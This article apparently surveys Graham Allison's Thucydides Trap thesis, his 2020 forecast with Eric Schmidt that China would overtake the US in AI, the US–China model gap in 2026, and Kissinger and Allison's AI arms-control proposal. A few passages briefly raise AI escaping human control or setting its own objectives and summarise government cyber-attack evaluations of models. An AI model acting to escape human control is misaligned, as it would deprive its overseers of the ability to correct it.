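# Graham Allison's Avoiding Great Power War Project and US–China AI Rivalry since 2019

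## Graham Allison, his Harvard project and the Thucydides Trap

Graham Allison, an American political scientist at Harvard University, argues that war becomes likely when a fast-rising state threatens to displace the dominant one, as he thinks China now threatens to displace the United States. He calls this danger Thucydides's Trap, after the Athenian general and historian who chronicled the war between Athens and Sparta in the fifth century BC. Since 2019 Allison has applied the idea to artificial intelligence (AI). He has warned that China could overtake the United States in AI, and later proposed that the two countries limit its dangers together, as Washington and Moscow once did with nuclear weapons. Some of this work comes from the Avoiding Great Power War Project, which his team runs at Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs.

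Much of Allison's career has concerned nuclear weapons. His first book, *Essence of Decision* (1971), is about the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. He was the founding dean of Harvard's Kennedy School of Government from 1977 to 1989 and advised the secretary of defense under Ronald Reagan. As an assistant secretary of defense in Bill Clinton's first term, he worked on the nuclear arsenal the Soviet Union left in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. According to his faculty profile, the Belfer Center's *Graham Allison*, that effort led to the elimination of more than 4,000 strategic warheads. He directed the Belfer Center from 1995 until July 2017, according to the Pacific Council's *Graham T. Allison*.

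### The project and its papers

The project's exact start date is unclear, but it had its name by December 2021, when "Avoiding Great Power War Project" appeared on the cover of *The Great Tech Rivalry* (Allison, Klyman and colleagues, 2021). The paper compares China and the United States in six technologies, beginning with AI. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of its outside reviewers, and his opinion of China's AI is also the paper's headline finding on that subject. The project's staff appears to be small. Two researchers, John McHugh and Jasper Boers, have each managed Allison's team, and both have degrees from programmes on China or in China.

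Two of Allison's best-known pieces on AI do not belong to the project in this sense. He wrote "Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?" (2020) with Schmidt, and the Belfer Center's page for the essay credits Project Syndicate, a distributor of opinion articles. "The Path to AI Arms Control" (2023), which he wrote with former secretary of state Henry Kissinger, appeared in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. According to a Belfer Center annual report, it was Kissinger's last published work.

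The term "Thucydides Trap" comes from earlier work at Harvard. Allison coined the phrase around 2011. In 2015 a Belfer Center team published a list of historical rivalries online, and Allison drew on it that September for his *Atlantic* essay "The Thucydides Trap". His book *Destined for War: Can America and China Escape Thucydides's Trap?* followed in 2017.

### How the trap works

In a paper for the Aspen Institute, *The U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, Allison defines the trap as the "dangerous dynamic" that occurs when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling power. In *Destined for War*, he describes the resulting strain as inevitable and a violent clash as "the rule, not the exception", meaning that war is likely but not certain.

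The process begins with a measurable shift in strength. Allison usually illustrates this with China's economy, which was a tenth the size of America's in 1980 and slightly larger by 2014. Those figures use purchasing power parity, which adjusts for local prices. At market exchange rates, China's economy was still only 60 percent the size of America's in 2014.

As the rising power grows stronger, it then comes to think it deserves more. Its leaders remember past slights and notice that other countries wrote the rules before their own country had much influence. Allison reports hearing this complaint from Chinese officials about the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The ruling power becomes fearful and sees these demands as ungrateful, since the rising power prospered under the order it wants to revise. Domestic politics hardens both positions, because ambitious politicians don't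 want their competitors to sound tougher on national security. Each side also strengthens its alliances, which involves it in its allies' disputes.

At this stage the two rivals may still have no wish to fight. In a talk at the Carnegie Council, *Destined for War* (2017), Allison said that a third party does something that one rival feels bound to answer. The other rival feels bound to answer that, and the exchange continues until both are at war. In Greece the third parties were two lesser cities, Corinth and Corcyra. When they came into conflict, Sparta backed Corinth, and Athens saw little choice but to back Corcyra. In the talk, Allison explicitly rejected two simpler explanations, that the rising power attacks because it feels strong or that the ruling power strikes early while it still can.

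Allison's preferred modern example is the First World War. According to the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, Germany's share of world manufacturing rose from 4.8 to 14.8 percent between 1860 and 1913, while Britain's fell from 19.9 to 13.6 percent. Kaiser Wilhelm II wanted Germany to have the standing of a world power to match its growth, and Admiral Alfred Tirpitz built him a navy. Tirpitz meant the fleet to earn British respect, but it frightened the British, who built more ships and moved closer to France and Russia. In 1907 Eyre Crowe, the Foreign Office's chief Germany watcher, advised his government that Germany's capabilities mattered more than its intentions, because German supremacy at sea would threaten Britain either way.

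Germany, the established power, had a similar fear of Russia, the rising one. German planners expected the Russian army to outnumber theirs by three to one by 1917. New French-funded railways were cutting Russian mobilisation to two weeks, while the German war plan assumed six. In June 1914, an assassin in Sarajevo killed the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, Germany's one dependable ally. Germany promised Austria-Hungary full support against Serbia because it feared losing that ally and facing Russia alone. Russia backed Serbia, Germany declared war on Russia and France, and Britain entered the war to prevent France from being crushed. Four years later, the emperors of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia had all lost their thrones.

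The example is a good one, but it fits the trap less neatly than Allison's summary suggests. The case file records that many German leaders favoured a preventive war while they could still beat Russia, which is one of the two stories Allison told the Carnegie Council to discard. In an interview with Walker in *The Spectre Of Havoc*, he distinguished a "Thucydidean rivalry" from the trap itself. A Thucydidean rivalry is any contest in which power is shifting quickly from a ruling to a rising state, and it can end in a war that one side deliberately starts. The trap is the part that misperception, accident and third-party provocation play in bringing on a war that neither side would have chosen.

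### The case file

Allison's evidence that such rivalries usually end badly is a list of 16 of them from the past 500 years. Twelve ended in war. The four that did not were:

- Portugal and Spain in the 1490s. The pope divided the newly discovered lands between them, and they adjusted his line in the Treaty of Tordesillas. Neither could easily afford a war, and both Catholic crowns feared excommunication.
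- Britain and the United States around 1900. Britain had nearer enemies, and it gave way in one dispute after another, from Venezuela to Alaska.
- The United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War.
- Britain and France, facing a reunified Germany since the 1990s. Allison calls this a "stretch case", because it is not over yet. He thinks it matters a good deal that Germany rose inside the NATO alliance and the European Union.

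The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* sets out the selection rules. The team went through standard histories of the great powers and noted every case they described of a major rising power challenging a major ruling one. Where historians disagreed, the team used *The New Cambridge Modern History* to decide. The project studies rapid shifts in the balance of power between the two states as a cause of war, which the team defines as a military conflict that kills at least 1,000 people a year. The team planned to add regional rivalries and lesser powers in a second phase.

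Allison concluded from this record in *The Atlantic* that war between the United States and China in the coming decades was "more likely than not". He has insisted ever since that he does not think it inevitable. He told the Aspen group that the most frequent misreading of his book comes from its title, because the publishers moved the question mark to the end of the subtitle. The Chinese edition's title is blunter and translates roughly as "there is bound to be a war". The book's stated aim is to prevent such a war, and Allison treats the four peaceful cases as evidence that leaders can do so.

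### Objections to the count

Social scientists have mostly criticized Allison's list of cases. Chan (2021), in *Why Thucydides' Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations*, objects to how Allison selects cases and measures power, and finds his causal argument underspecified. A replication study at New York University found that the Belfer team never created formal measures of "rising" and "ruling" but took the terms from history books. The researchers also thought war was the wrong outcome to count, because relations between states can go badly wrong without it.

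The Belfer team responds to concerns about selection by saying that it tried to include every case since 1500, and that a complete set cannot be a biased sample. That works only if someone else applying the same rules would arrive at the same set, and the team concedes that scholars have no agreed measure of national power. The team also relied on general histories, which cover rivalries that led to great wars at length but may say little about a state that quietly overtakes another. Hanania, in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, points to recent shifts of this kind, such as China's economy passing those of Japan and Russia, none of which led to war. It would take eight more peaceful cases to bring the share of wars down to half, so a few omissions would not change the finding that most cases ended in war, but nobody can say how many are missing.

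The coding also tilts towards counting cases as wars. The threshold of 1,000 deaths a year is low for an argument about catastrophe, and Allison told the Carnegie Council that he was not much interested in wars of that size. Some of the rivalries are also very long. The case file treats the Habsburgs and the Ottomans as one case, with wars from 1526 to 1699, and it would have been remarkable for two early modern empires with a common frontier to avoid even one war of that size in 170 years. The Second World War appears twice, once for Germany and once for Japan.

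The lack of a comparison group is more damaging than any of this. The list shows how often rivals fought when power was shifting between them, but not how often great powers fought when it wasn't, so it can't show how much danger the shift adds. The general rate of great-power war was high. *Graham Allison Sees 'Mutual Deterrence' Stabilizing China-U.S. Relations* (Xu, 2026) reports that Allison told an audience in Davos in January 2026 that great powers had fought every generation or two for the past thousand years.

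In an appendix to his book, which Hanania quotes, Allison agrees that the file is too small to support laws or statistics and says he meant it to "explore a phenomenon". Hanania finds this evasive, with reason, because Allison cannot reject statistical standards while telling readers of *The Atlantic* that the historical record makes war more likely than not. If the file is a collection of instructive stories, the figure of 12 out of 16 is very weak evidence that war is likely.

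Some of the cases do not illustrate the trap in Allison's narrower sense, in which accidents and third parties drag unwilling rivals into war. According to the case file, Bismarck contrived the provocation that led France to attack Prussia in 1870, and France went to war believing it had to stop Prussia before it grew stronger. Japan opened its war with Russia in 1904 with a surprise attack, and Hitler invaded Poland. Because someone chose each of these wars, they support the claim that power shifts are dangerous, but not the claim that rivals are drawn into war against their will.

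### The reading of Thucydides

Classicists object instead to Allison's reading of Thucydides. Allison builds on one sentence, in which Thucydides writes that the rise of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta made war inevitable. The translation depends on the Greek word *ananke*, or necessity. The scholar Jaffe disputes Allison's interpretation of the word in Bowdoin College's *Avoiding the Drift to War* (2018), having examined what Thucydides meant by it in a 2017 book on the outbreak of the war. A harsher review, SupChina's *There is no Thucydides Trap* (2017), argues that the historians Donald Kagan and Ernst Badian proved long ago that the Greek text contains no such trap, and complains that neither man appears in Allison's index. Platias and Trigkas, in *Unravelling the Thucydides' Trap*, consider the *History* the work most often read selectively in the field.

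Allison maintains that he never needed the strong sense of "inevitable". He told the Carnegie Council that it would be a mistake to call war inevitable under these conditions. A student website, *Counterarguments*, offers a similar defence, that Thucydides used the word as hyperbole. This preserves the modern argument, which depends on modern evidence. But it somewhat weakens the authority Allison borrows from Thucydides, since he regularly presents the theory as Thucydides's idea and not his own, and the sentence he quotes for it is stronger than anything he is willing to defend.

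### Nuclear weapons

All twelve wars on the list began before any two rivals both had nuclear weapons. China and the United States both have them, which may change the logic entirely. Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other even after being struck first, because enough of its weapons, such as those on submarines at sea, would survive a surprise attack. Neither side can therefore gain by attacking first.

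Allison accepts the premise, and likes to quote Reagan's maxim that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. But he told Walker that leaders may still have to *risk* such a war, because a country that would never do so could not protect its allies. His evidence is the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which President Kennedy put the odds of a war that would kill 100 million people at one in three, and went ahead. Allison also cites the Korean War, in which Mao's China attacked the forces of a nuclear-armed United States in 1950. Korea is the weaker example because China had no bomb at the time. It shows that a nuclear monopoly does not always deter, but it did not involve MAD.

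Victor Gao (Gao Zhikai), a vice president of the Chinese think tank Center for China and Globalization, pressed the nuclear objection in a November 2026 piece for the news site ifeng. Gao (2026) allowed that the theory might hold between states without nuclear weapons, but called applying it to China and the United States a plain fallacy. He wants Allison to admit publicly that his conclusions rest on conventional wars. He argues that America cannot defeat China without grave harm to itself, so the two countries face an "inevitable peace". He also thinks the theory does damage, because officials in Washington who believe that war must come and that China grows stronger every year may decide it is better to fight early.

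Gao is right about the wars, and the rest of the list supports his argument more than he acknowledges. The Cold War is the only rivalry in the file between two nuclear superpowers, and it ended without a war between them. But a single case is weak evidence that peace is inevitable, particularly when it includes the Cuban missile crisis. Mutual assured destruction also removes the reason for a deliberate attack, whereas Allison's trap concerns wars that nobody intends. A collision near Taiwan could start a fight that each government expected to keep small. Nuclear weapons give both governments a strong motive to stop such a fight, and it is reasonable to think this makes escalation into a major war much less likely than it was in 1914, but they do not guarantee that either side will stop in time.

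Allison has moved some way towards this view. At Davos he said that the two countries' only alternative to coexistence was "co-destruction", and called this a foundation for better relations. He also spoke there of "mutual deterrence", by which he meant each country's ability to wreck the other's economy, after China had answered American tariffs by tightening its control of rare earths. He still named Taiwan as the most likely trigger for a war. Gao regards these remarks as an attempt to rescue a theory that nuclear weapons had invalidated from the start.

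However, Gao expects the peace to last only if China is strong, its army is unbeatable, and the United States clearly sees both. Tirpitz reasoned in much the same way about the German fleet. A secure nuclear arsenal deters better than Tirpitz's battleships did, because the other side cannot offset it by building more weapons of its own. But Gao also includes warships, shipyards and fighter aircraft in China's strength, and a Chinese effort to win respect with these could alarm Washington much as the German navy alarmed London.

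## The claim that China would overtake the United States in AI

AI matters to Allison's argument because he expects it to play a large part in deciding which country is richer and stronger. If China is catching up in AI, the United States has more reason to fear for its position, and the trap becomes more dangerous. In *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, an August 2020 Belfer Center essay, he and Eric Schmidt argued that China was catching up.

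Allison and Schmidt explain the military side with an example from air combat. A fighter pilot repeatedly observes, gets his bearings, decides and acts, and the pilot who completes this loop faster wins. AI completes it many times faster than any human, so they expect it to become irresponsible to send a human pilot against an AI-piloted aircraft. They add that the country leading in a technology is the first to learn which weapons it makes obsolete. In 1914, after Britain had spent its money on a battle fleet, a single German submarine sank three of its armoured cruisers in one morning.

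In Allison's account of the trap, the ruling power's fear helps to bring on the war, yet he and Schmidt wrote that they meant to "sound an alarm". Talk of an arms race was already spreading quickly. Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding, in *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, counted fewer than 300 Google results for "AI arms race" before 2016 and more than 50,000 by 2018. Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, argued that a mix of competition and cooperation would serve American interests better than racing. Allison and Schmidt also wanted some cooperation, and their alarm is easier to defend if they were right about China.

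### Schmidt's part in the essay

An earlier version, *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, appeared in The National Interest under Allison's name alone. He wrote that he had spent a year working with an unnamed "prominent leader in the technology industry". He also described 2016 as "three years ago", which dates the text to 2019. The August 2020 version added Schmidt's name and changed "I" to "we", so the unnamed leader was evidently Schmidt. Most of the figures stayed the same, so the 2020 essay largely describes 2018 and 2019.

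Schmidt had a stake in the argument. He had led Google, and in 2020 he chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to work out how the United States could keep its lead. The essay ends with advice to that commission. Allison and Schmidt also list antitrust action and further regulation of big American technology companies, which include Google, among the country's handicaps. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* names Schmidt and the Special Competitive Studies Project, the think tank he founded after the commission, among those who appear to have shaped the Biden administration's view of a race with China.

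The 2019 version quotes Schmidt on how data analysis might have won the Cold War for the Soviet Union and introduces him only as a former head of Google. The 2020 version, which Schmidt co-wrote, keeps the quotation, so he is in effect citing himself.

### The six indicators

Allison and Schmidt call China a "full-spectrum peer competitor", meaning a rival of equal standing in both commercial and national security uses of AI. They reject the term "near-peer competitor", which many American security officials preferred. Their claim is mainly about how companies and armies use AI, and only partly about who builds the best systems. Their evidence falls under six headings. The table gives a leading figure for each, next to the corresponding figure from the AI chapter of *The Great Tech Rivalry*, the 2021 paper by Allison and colleagues.

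| Indicator | 2020 essay | 2021 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 900 million WeChat Pay users in China, 22 million Apple Pay users in the US | 900 million and 44 million |
| Financial markets | 9 of the 20 most valuable internet companies are Chinese; top ten AI startups split evenly | 7 of the 20; 7 of the ten startups are American |
| Papers and patents | US to fall to second in the most-cited 1 percent of AI papers by 2025 | Same forecast |
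| Competitions | 84 Chinese and 52 American gold medals at the informatics Olympiad for schools | 88 and 55 |
| Talent | 1.3 million science and technology graduates a year in China, 300,000 in the US | Still four times as many |
| National environment | Chinese willing to share personal data outnumber the unwilling five to one; Americans split evenly | Not among the AI chapter's indicators |

The essay also reports that the Chinese speech company iFlytek had 700 million users, compared with 375 million for Apple's Siri, and that the drone maker DJI held 70 percent of the world market. Chinese teams took the top five places in a 2018 face recognition contest. Nearly all of this evidence is commercial. Allison and Schmidt concede that both countries' armed forces were trying to catch up with private companies. They also expected the United States to stay ahead in advanced semiconductors, quantum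 computing and business software for another decade. The term "full-spectrum" was therefore too strong even for the evidence they gave.

Some of the numbers are also weaker than they look. The essay says China received half of all venture capital for AI in 2018, but the article it cites was published in February 2018 and covered 2017. The essay also counts 219 Chinese machines among the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, against 116 American ones, but the headline of the cited source adds that the United States kept its advantage in performance.

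The payment figures illustrate what the indicators measure. WeChat Pay had about 41 users for every American user of Apple Pay. Chinese customers use the app to buy coffee, borrow and transfer money, and their transactions leave detailed records. An AI system can learn from those records who is likely to repay a loan, so WeChat Pay gave Chinese companies a lot of useful data. But Apple Pay did not represent American payments well, because most Americans paid by card, and card companies keep records too. By the 2021 paper, Apple Pay's users had doubled and the ratio had halved, but this did not mean that American AI had become twice as good.

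User numbers are even less informative about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models learn mainly from text and computer code, so records of coffee purchases add little. Jason Matheny, then director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued in a co-written report that China's data advantage was exaggerated and that data was not "a general-purpose resource". Meng's *Think China's data is an unbeatable AI advantage?* describes another study, which identified five things that make data valuable and found China behind in some of them. Allison and Schmidt nevertheless called China the Saudi Arabia of data. The 2021 paper repeats the comparison, although it lists Matheny among its key sources.

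### The forecast and the advice

Allison and Schmidt thought the outcome depended on the kind of progress made over the next decade. If companies mostly applied known methods, which the essay calls implementation, China would have the advantage because it had more data and more people to clean it. Breakthroughs on the scale of deep learning would favor the United States, since half of the leading researchers worked for American companies.

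Their "best judgment" was that, on the current trajectory, the United States would keep a narrow lead for five years, after which China would catch up and "pass us quickly". That would end the American lead around August 2025. They gave no probability and did not define what passing would involve. Elsewhere they wrote of China overtaking the United States in applying AI during the decade ahead, which would run to 2030.

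They did not think China was bound to win, and offered five pointers for an American strategy:

- Americans should recognise that they have a serious competitor.
- The country should try to be the smartest and not the biggest, by recruiting from the whole world while China relies on its own people.
- It should make use of English as the common language of science and business.
- It should build on the head start of American platforms such as Android and Instagram.
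- It should compete hard but cooperate where neither country can protect itself alone.

The advice on recruiting has the best support. According to the 2021 paper, more than half of the graduate-level computer scientists working in the United States were born abroad. More than 80 percent of foreign students who earn AI doctorates there stay for at least five years, as do more than 90 percent of those from China.

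### What changed in the 2021 paper

Allison's team kept the main finding, most of the supporting examples, and the contrast between implementation and breakthroughs. They corrected a mistake about which Go champion a Chinese program had beaten. They updated the financial figures, which had shifted in the United States' favor, but kept the sentence "Financial markets reflect these realities." The AI chapter replaces the five-year forecast with a quotation from Schmidt's commission, which thought China could surpass the United States within a decade if trends did not change.

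The paper credits the phrase "full-spectrum peer competitor" to Schmidt alone, but its footnote cites the essay he wrote with Allison, who had already used the phrase in print in 2019. Schmidt also reviewed the paper and is listed first among the chapter's key sources, followed by others that include his commission and one of its members, Matheny. The finding could still be correct, but these sources are much less independent of each other than they appear in the list.

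### The gap in late 2026

The United States kept a narrow lead for five years. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index, found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and always by at least four. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

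The strongest evidence that China had drawn level came in July, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Kimi beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding, which produces what users see. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reported that Kimi still trailed each company's newest model on a broader ranking. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up.

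Kimi did much worse at hacking. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. These tests were preliminary and covered a small set of tasks, but the differences are large.

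Percentage estimates of the gap are harder to interpret. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of about 3 percent, down from 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. The same article cites a Stanford University figure of 2.7 percent for March. The two groups can't have been measuring the same thing, and a small difference in average scores can hide a large one on the hardest tasks.

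At a Harvard forum that Allison moderated on 5 October 2026, Jake Sullivan, who was Joe Biden's national security adviser, put the American lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Ylli Bajraktari, who led Schmidt's commission and now runs the Special Competitive Studies Project, agreed that the United States was ahead but called the race increasingly "neck and neck". Sullivan's figure is a reasonable middle estimate, between CAISI's eight months and the two to three months that Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University gave China Daily. Allison and Schmidt were therefore right that the lead would be narrow, but China has not passed the United States in frontier models, more than a year after the end of their five-year forecast.

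Their forecast about research papers was more accurate. Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford's AI Index, reports that China has 41 percent of top AI papers and ranks first in publications. That may not be the same measure as the most-cited 1 percent, but it is consistent with the forecast. Despite its lead in papers, China still trails the United States in notable models, 30 to 50, according to the same summary.

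China has a better claim to be ahead in implementation. In the 30 days to early October, a DeepSeek model was the most used on OpenRouter, a service where developers choose among many companies' models, and another Chinese model came third. OpenRouter is only one part of the market. Burrows argues in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* that in most sectors, using AI widely matters more than having the largest model. In *Who'll win AI race?*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman told Sweet (2026) that most users will increasingly get by with less than the best model, but that the second-best may not work at all for cybersecurity and military espionage. If Furman is right, the hacking tests matter more for the trap than the coding rankings do, because the ruling power chiefly fears for its security.

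### Brain power and computing power

The American lead in 2026 suggests that Allison and Schmidt were wrong to write that in AI, "brain power matters more than computing power," a claim they made just before listing China's graduate numbers. Sullivan credited the lead largely to chips. He said China makes about 4 percent as many as Nvidia, although smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40 percent. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that limited computing power was holding Chinese developers back. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

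Deliberate American policy causes part of the shortage. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to restrict sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, but a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for large-scale access of this kind, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). People familiar with Moonshot's plans told the newspaper that losing all overseas computing could lengthen the time between the company's major releases from six months to a year or more. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible gap at up to nine months.

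Still, Chinese developers have evidently used good engineering to make up for a large shortage of chips. Epoch AI's estimates, which are rough for OpenAI, imply that Moonshot trained its Kimi K2 Thinking model in 2025 with about a sixteenth of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi scored 145 on Epoch's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5.

Some of that skill may come from American models, however. Many Chinese developers use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found increasingly sophisticated forms of distillation. American companies have begun to block it, and one of The Business Times' sources said this had helped delay the next flagship model from the Chinese developer Z.AI. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026),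 in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, therefore separate China's homegrown abilities from those it gains from the United States through means such as distillation and smuggled chips. The distinction matters for the 2020 forecast because copying American models can bring China close to the United States but is unlikely to put it ahead.

Some of Allison's contemporaries judged the role of hardware better. In a CSET brief from around the time of the essay, Imbrie, Kania and Laskai agreed that China excelled in commercial applications. But they treated hardware as one of the three building blocks of AI, along with data and algorithms, and saw American semiconductors as an advantage that would be hard to copy quickly. They also warned that high valuations of Chinese AI startups might reflect a bubble. Allison's team gave hardware a little more weight in 2021.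 Their AI chapter leaves out the line about brain power, and they added hardware to the kinds of breakthrough that would favour the United States.

### A conditional warning

Allison and Schmidt saw earlier than many Americans that China would become a close competitor. Zhang thinks China was two to three years behind in large models before DeepSeek's breakthrough. If so, Allison and Schmidt were wrong to call China a peer in every respect in 2020, but right that it was catching up. Their forecast also applied only if the trajectory stayed the same, and it changed as the United States restricted China's access to chips and American companies spent enormous sums on data centres.

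This condition makes the forecast very hard to refute, because its defenders can count an American lead as proof that the warning worked. To credit the essay with that lead, they would have to show that Americans acted on its advice. Export controls are not among the essay's five pointers, although Schmidt's commission did recommend tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in its final report of March 2021. American companies had strong commercial reasons to build data centres anyway. Anyone who believed that brain power mattered more than computing power would also have had little reason to start with chips.

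## The case for AI arms control between the United States and China

Allison and Schmidt wanted the United States to win the AI race, but they also listed five questions about unlimited competition that left them uneasy. In 2023 Allison and Henry Kissinger took up several of these questions and proposed that Washington and Beijing begin talks on AI arms control, meaning limits that rivals accept, tacitly or by agreement, on their weapons or how they use them.

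### Five unanswered questions

In their 2020 Belfer Center essay, Allison and Schmidt asked:

- Could machines a thousand times smarter than humans escape human control? They were sceptical, but had seen science fiction become fact faster than they expected.
- Might AI, left to itself, drift in small ways that eventually add up to a catastrophe? Kissinger had raised this worry, and they called it "Kissinger's Specter".
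- Was this a second "Stimson moment"? In 1945 President Truman asked his secretary of war, Henry Stimson, to think about sharing the atomic bomb with the Soviet Union, in the hope of avoiding an arms race. That effort failed. Allison and Schmidt thought a joint American and Chinese approach to military AI might fail too, but was worth exploring.
- Would the AI race reach a plateau like MAD, where neither side can gain by attacking?
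- Did the two countries have shared interests that they had overlooked? The Cold War superpowers discovered theirs through a series of close calls, and went on to set up a hotline and sign treaties.

The question of whether AI's advantages will plateau matters most for the Thucydides Trap. Once the superpowers had reached mutual assured destruction, more weapons added little, and Allison and Schmidt give this stalemate some credit for the long peace since 1945. They looked for an equivalent in AI and could not find one. If none exists, a lead in AI may keep producing new advantages, and power may keep shifting quickly between the United States and China, which Allison considers dangerous.

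### The 2023 proposal

In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) looked to nuclear history for guidance. Kissinger became Richard Nixon's national security adviser in 1969, when the Soviet arsenal had grown too large for the United States to count on superiority, and he helped negotiate the first treaties limiting it. He had also written a book on AI with Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. He and Allison spent two years discussing the technology with industry leaders before writing the article.

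The argument starts from the idea that deadly rivals can find common interests while still racing each other. Washington and Moscow agreed informally not to interfere with each other's surveillance, and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere to protect their own citizens from fallout. Each also worried that terrorists might steal the other's weapons, so they discussed how to keep those weapons secure. Both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb, which led to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

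Kissinger and Allison argue that only the United States and China have the talent, research institutes and computing power to train the most advanced models. The two governments could therefore set the first rules, as the United States and the Soviet Union had in the Cold War. But they would have to act before their armed forces and security agencies depended on AI, and before machines began to set their own objectives, which some experts expected by about 2028.

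Lamberth and Scharre find in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that agreements work better when fewer states have to join, but they also show how quickly a trained model can spread. Developers released open equivalents of OpenAI's GPT-3 and its image generator DALL·E after 14 and 15 months, respectively, and Meta's LLaMA leaked onto an internet forum. A country that could never train such a model can still run a copy. The United States and China would therefore have to agree to control the release and theft of models as well as their training, and they could not recall models already in circulation.

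Kissinger and Allison acknowledge three large differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Private companies develop AI, and they are likely to give too little weight to national interests. AI is digital, so inspectors cannot count it as they count missiles. It also advances too fast for negotiations that last decades. With these differences in mind, they made four main proposals:

- President Biden and President Xi should meet privately around the time of the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco in November 2023. Each would explain how he judged the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting dangers.
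- The leaders should appoint an advisory group of American and Chinese scientists and other experts. It would follow the model of Track II dialogue, in which the participants do not formally represent their governments.
- The United States should set up a national commission, like the one Schmidt had chaired, to propose mandatory safeguards. These would include testing new models for extreme risks before release.
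- Governments should eventually negotiate an international framework and create an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes.

Kissinger and Allison's list is cautious for an article about arms control. They name no weapon, model or military use that either country should give up, and leave the two leaders to decide that.

### Do great powers ever hold back?

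Kissinger and Allison are much less patient with bolder proposals. Elon Musk had called for a six-month pause in AI development, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to abolish AI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus wanted a global body to control it. Kissinger and Allison compare these proposals to the 1946 American plan to hand all atomic weapons to a United Nations authority, which the Soviet Union rejected. They claim that no great power has ever forgone a technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. In *The National Insecurity of AI* (2024), Allison attributes this claim to Kissinger alone.

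The history of biological weapons makes the claim look too strong. In November 1969 Nixon, whose national security adviser was Kissinger, ended the American programme to develop and produce them without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The counterexample is imperfect because the United States had already built such weapons and could rely on nuclear ones to deter a biological attack. But it shows that a great power can give up a terrible weapon on its own when it has another way to protect itself.

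The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, but secretly built up a huge biological weapons programme. Lamberth and Scharre nevertheless count biological weapons among the successful early bans, along with blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in space. They conclude from the wider record that states mostly accept limits on weapons of little military value. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, but governments have kept them because they find them much more useful. Washington and Beijing both expect AI to be extremely useful, so the example of 1969 supports banning particular uses much better than it supports a general pause.

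The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which *The Path to AI Arms Control* includes among the achievements of arms control, is harder to reconcile with the claim about great powers. Each superpower feared that the other's missile defences would make its own deterrent useless, and both agreed to limit them. The claim is therefore plausible only if it concerns a country that holds back alone, and in that case it is no argument against a pause that both countries observe. If it also covers mutual restraint, it counts against Kissinger and Allison's proposal as well as a pause, because they want the two governments to prevent the "most dangerous advances" in AI, which a fearful rival would be least willing to give up.

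### Racing and agreeing at the same time

In 2024, after a week of discussions on AI at the Aspen Strategy Group, a forum of former officials and business leaders, Allison wrote that American security experts almost unanimously believed the United States must stay ahead, and that Xi had the same ambition for China. He still thought Washington should talk to Beijing, although many strategists considered this futile.

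In his account, each superpower would have liked a nuclear monopoly but preferred sharing the bomb with one rival to sharing it with several, so both had a reason to stop it from spreading. Once both had the bomb, each also wanted the other to keep tight control of it. American engineers developed electronic locks that prevented anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorization, and the United States was safer if Soviet weapons had them too.

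Arms control works well for limits that have little effect on who wins the AI race. The United States and China can compete to build the best model while both try to keep terrorists from using AI to make a virus. A limit on the speed of research is much harder to agree on, because it tends to preserve the current ranking, which gives the country in second place an obvious reason to refuse.

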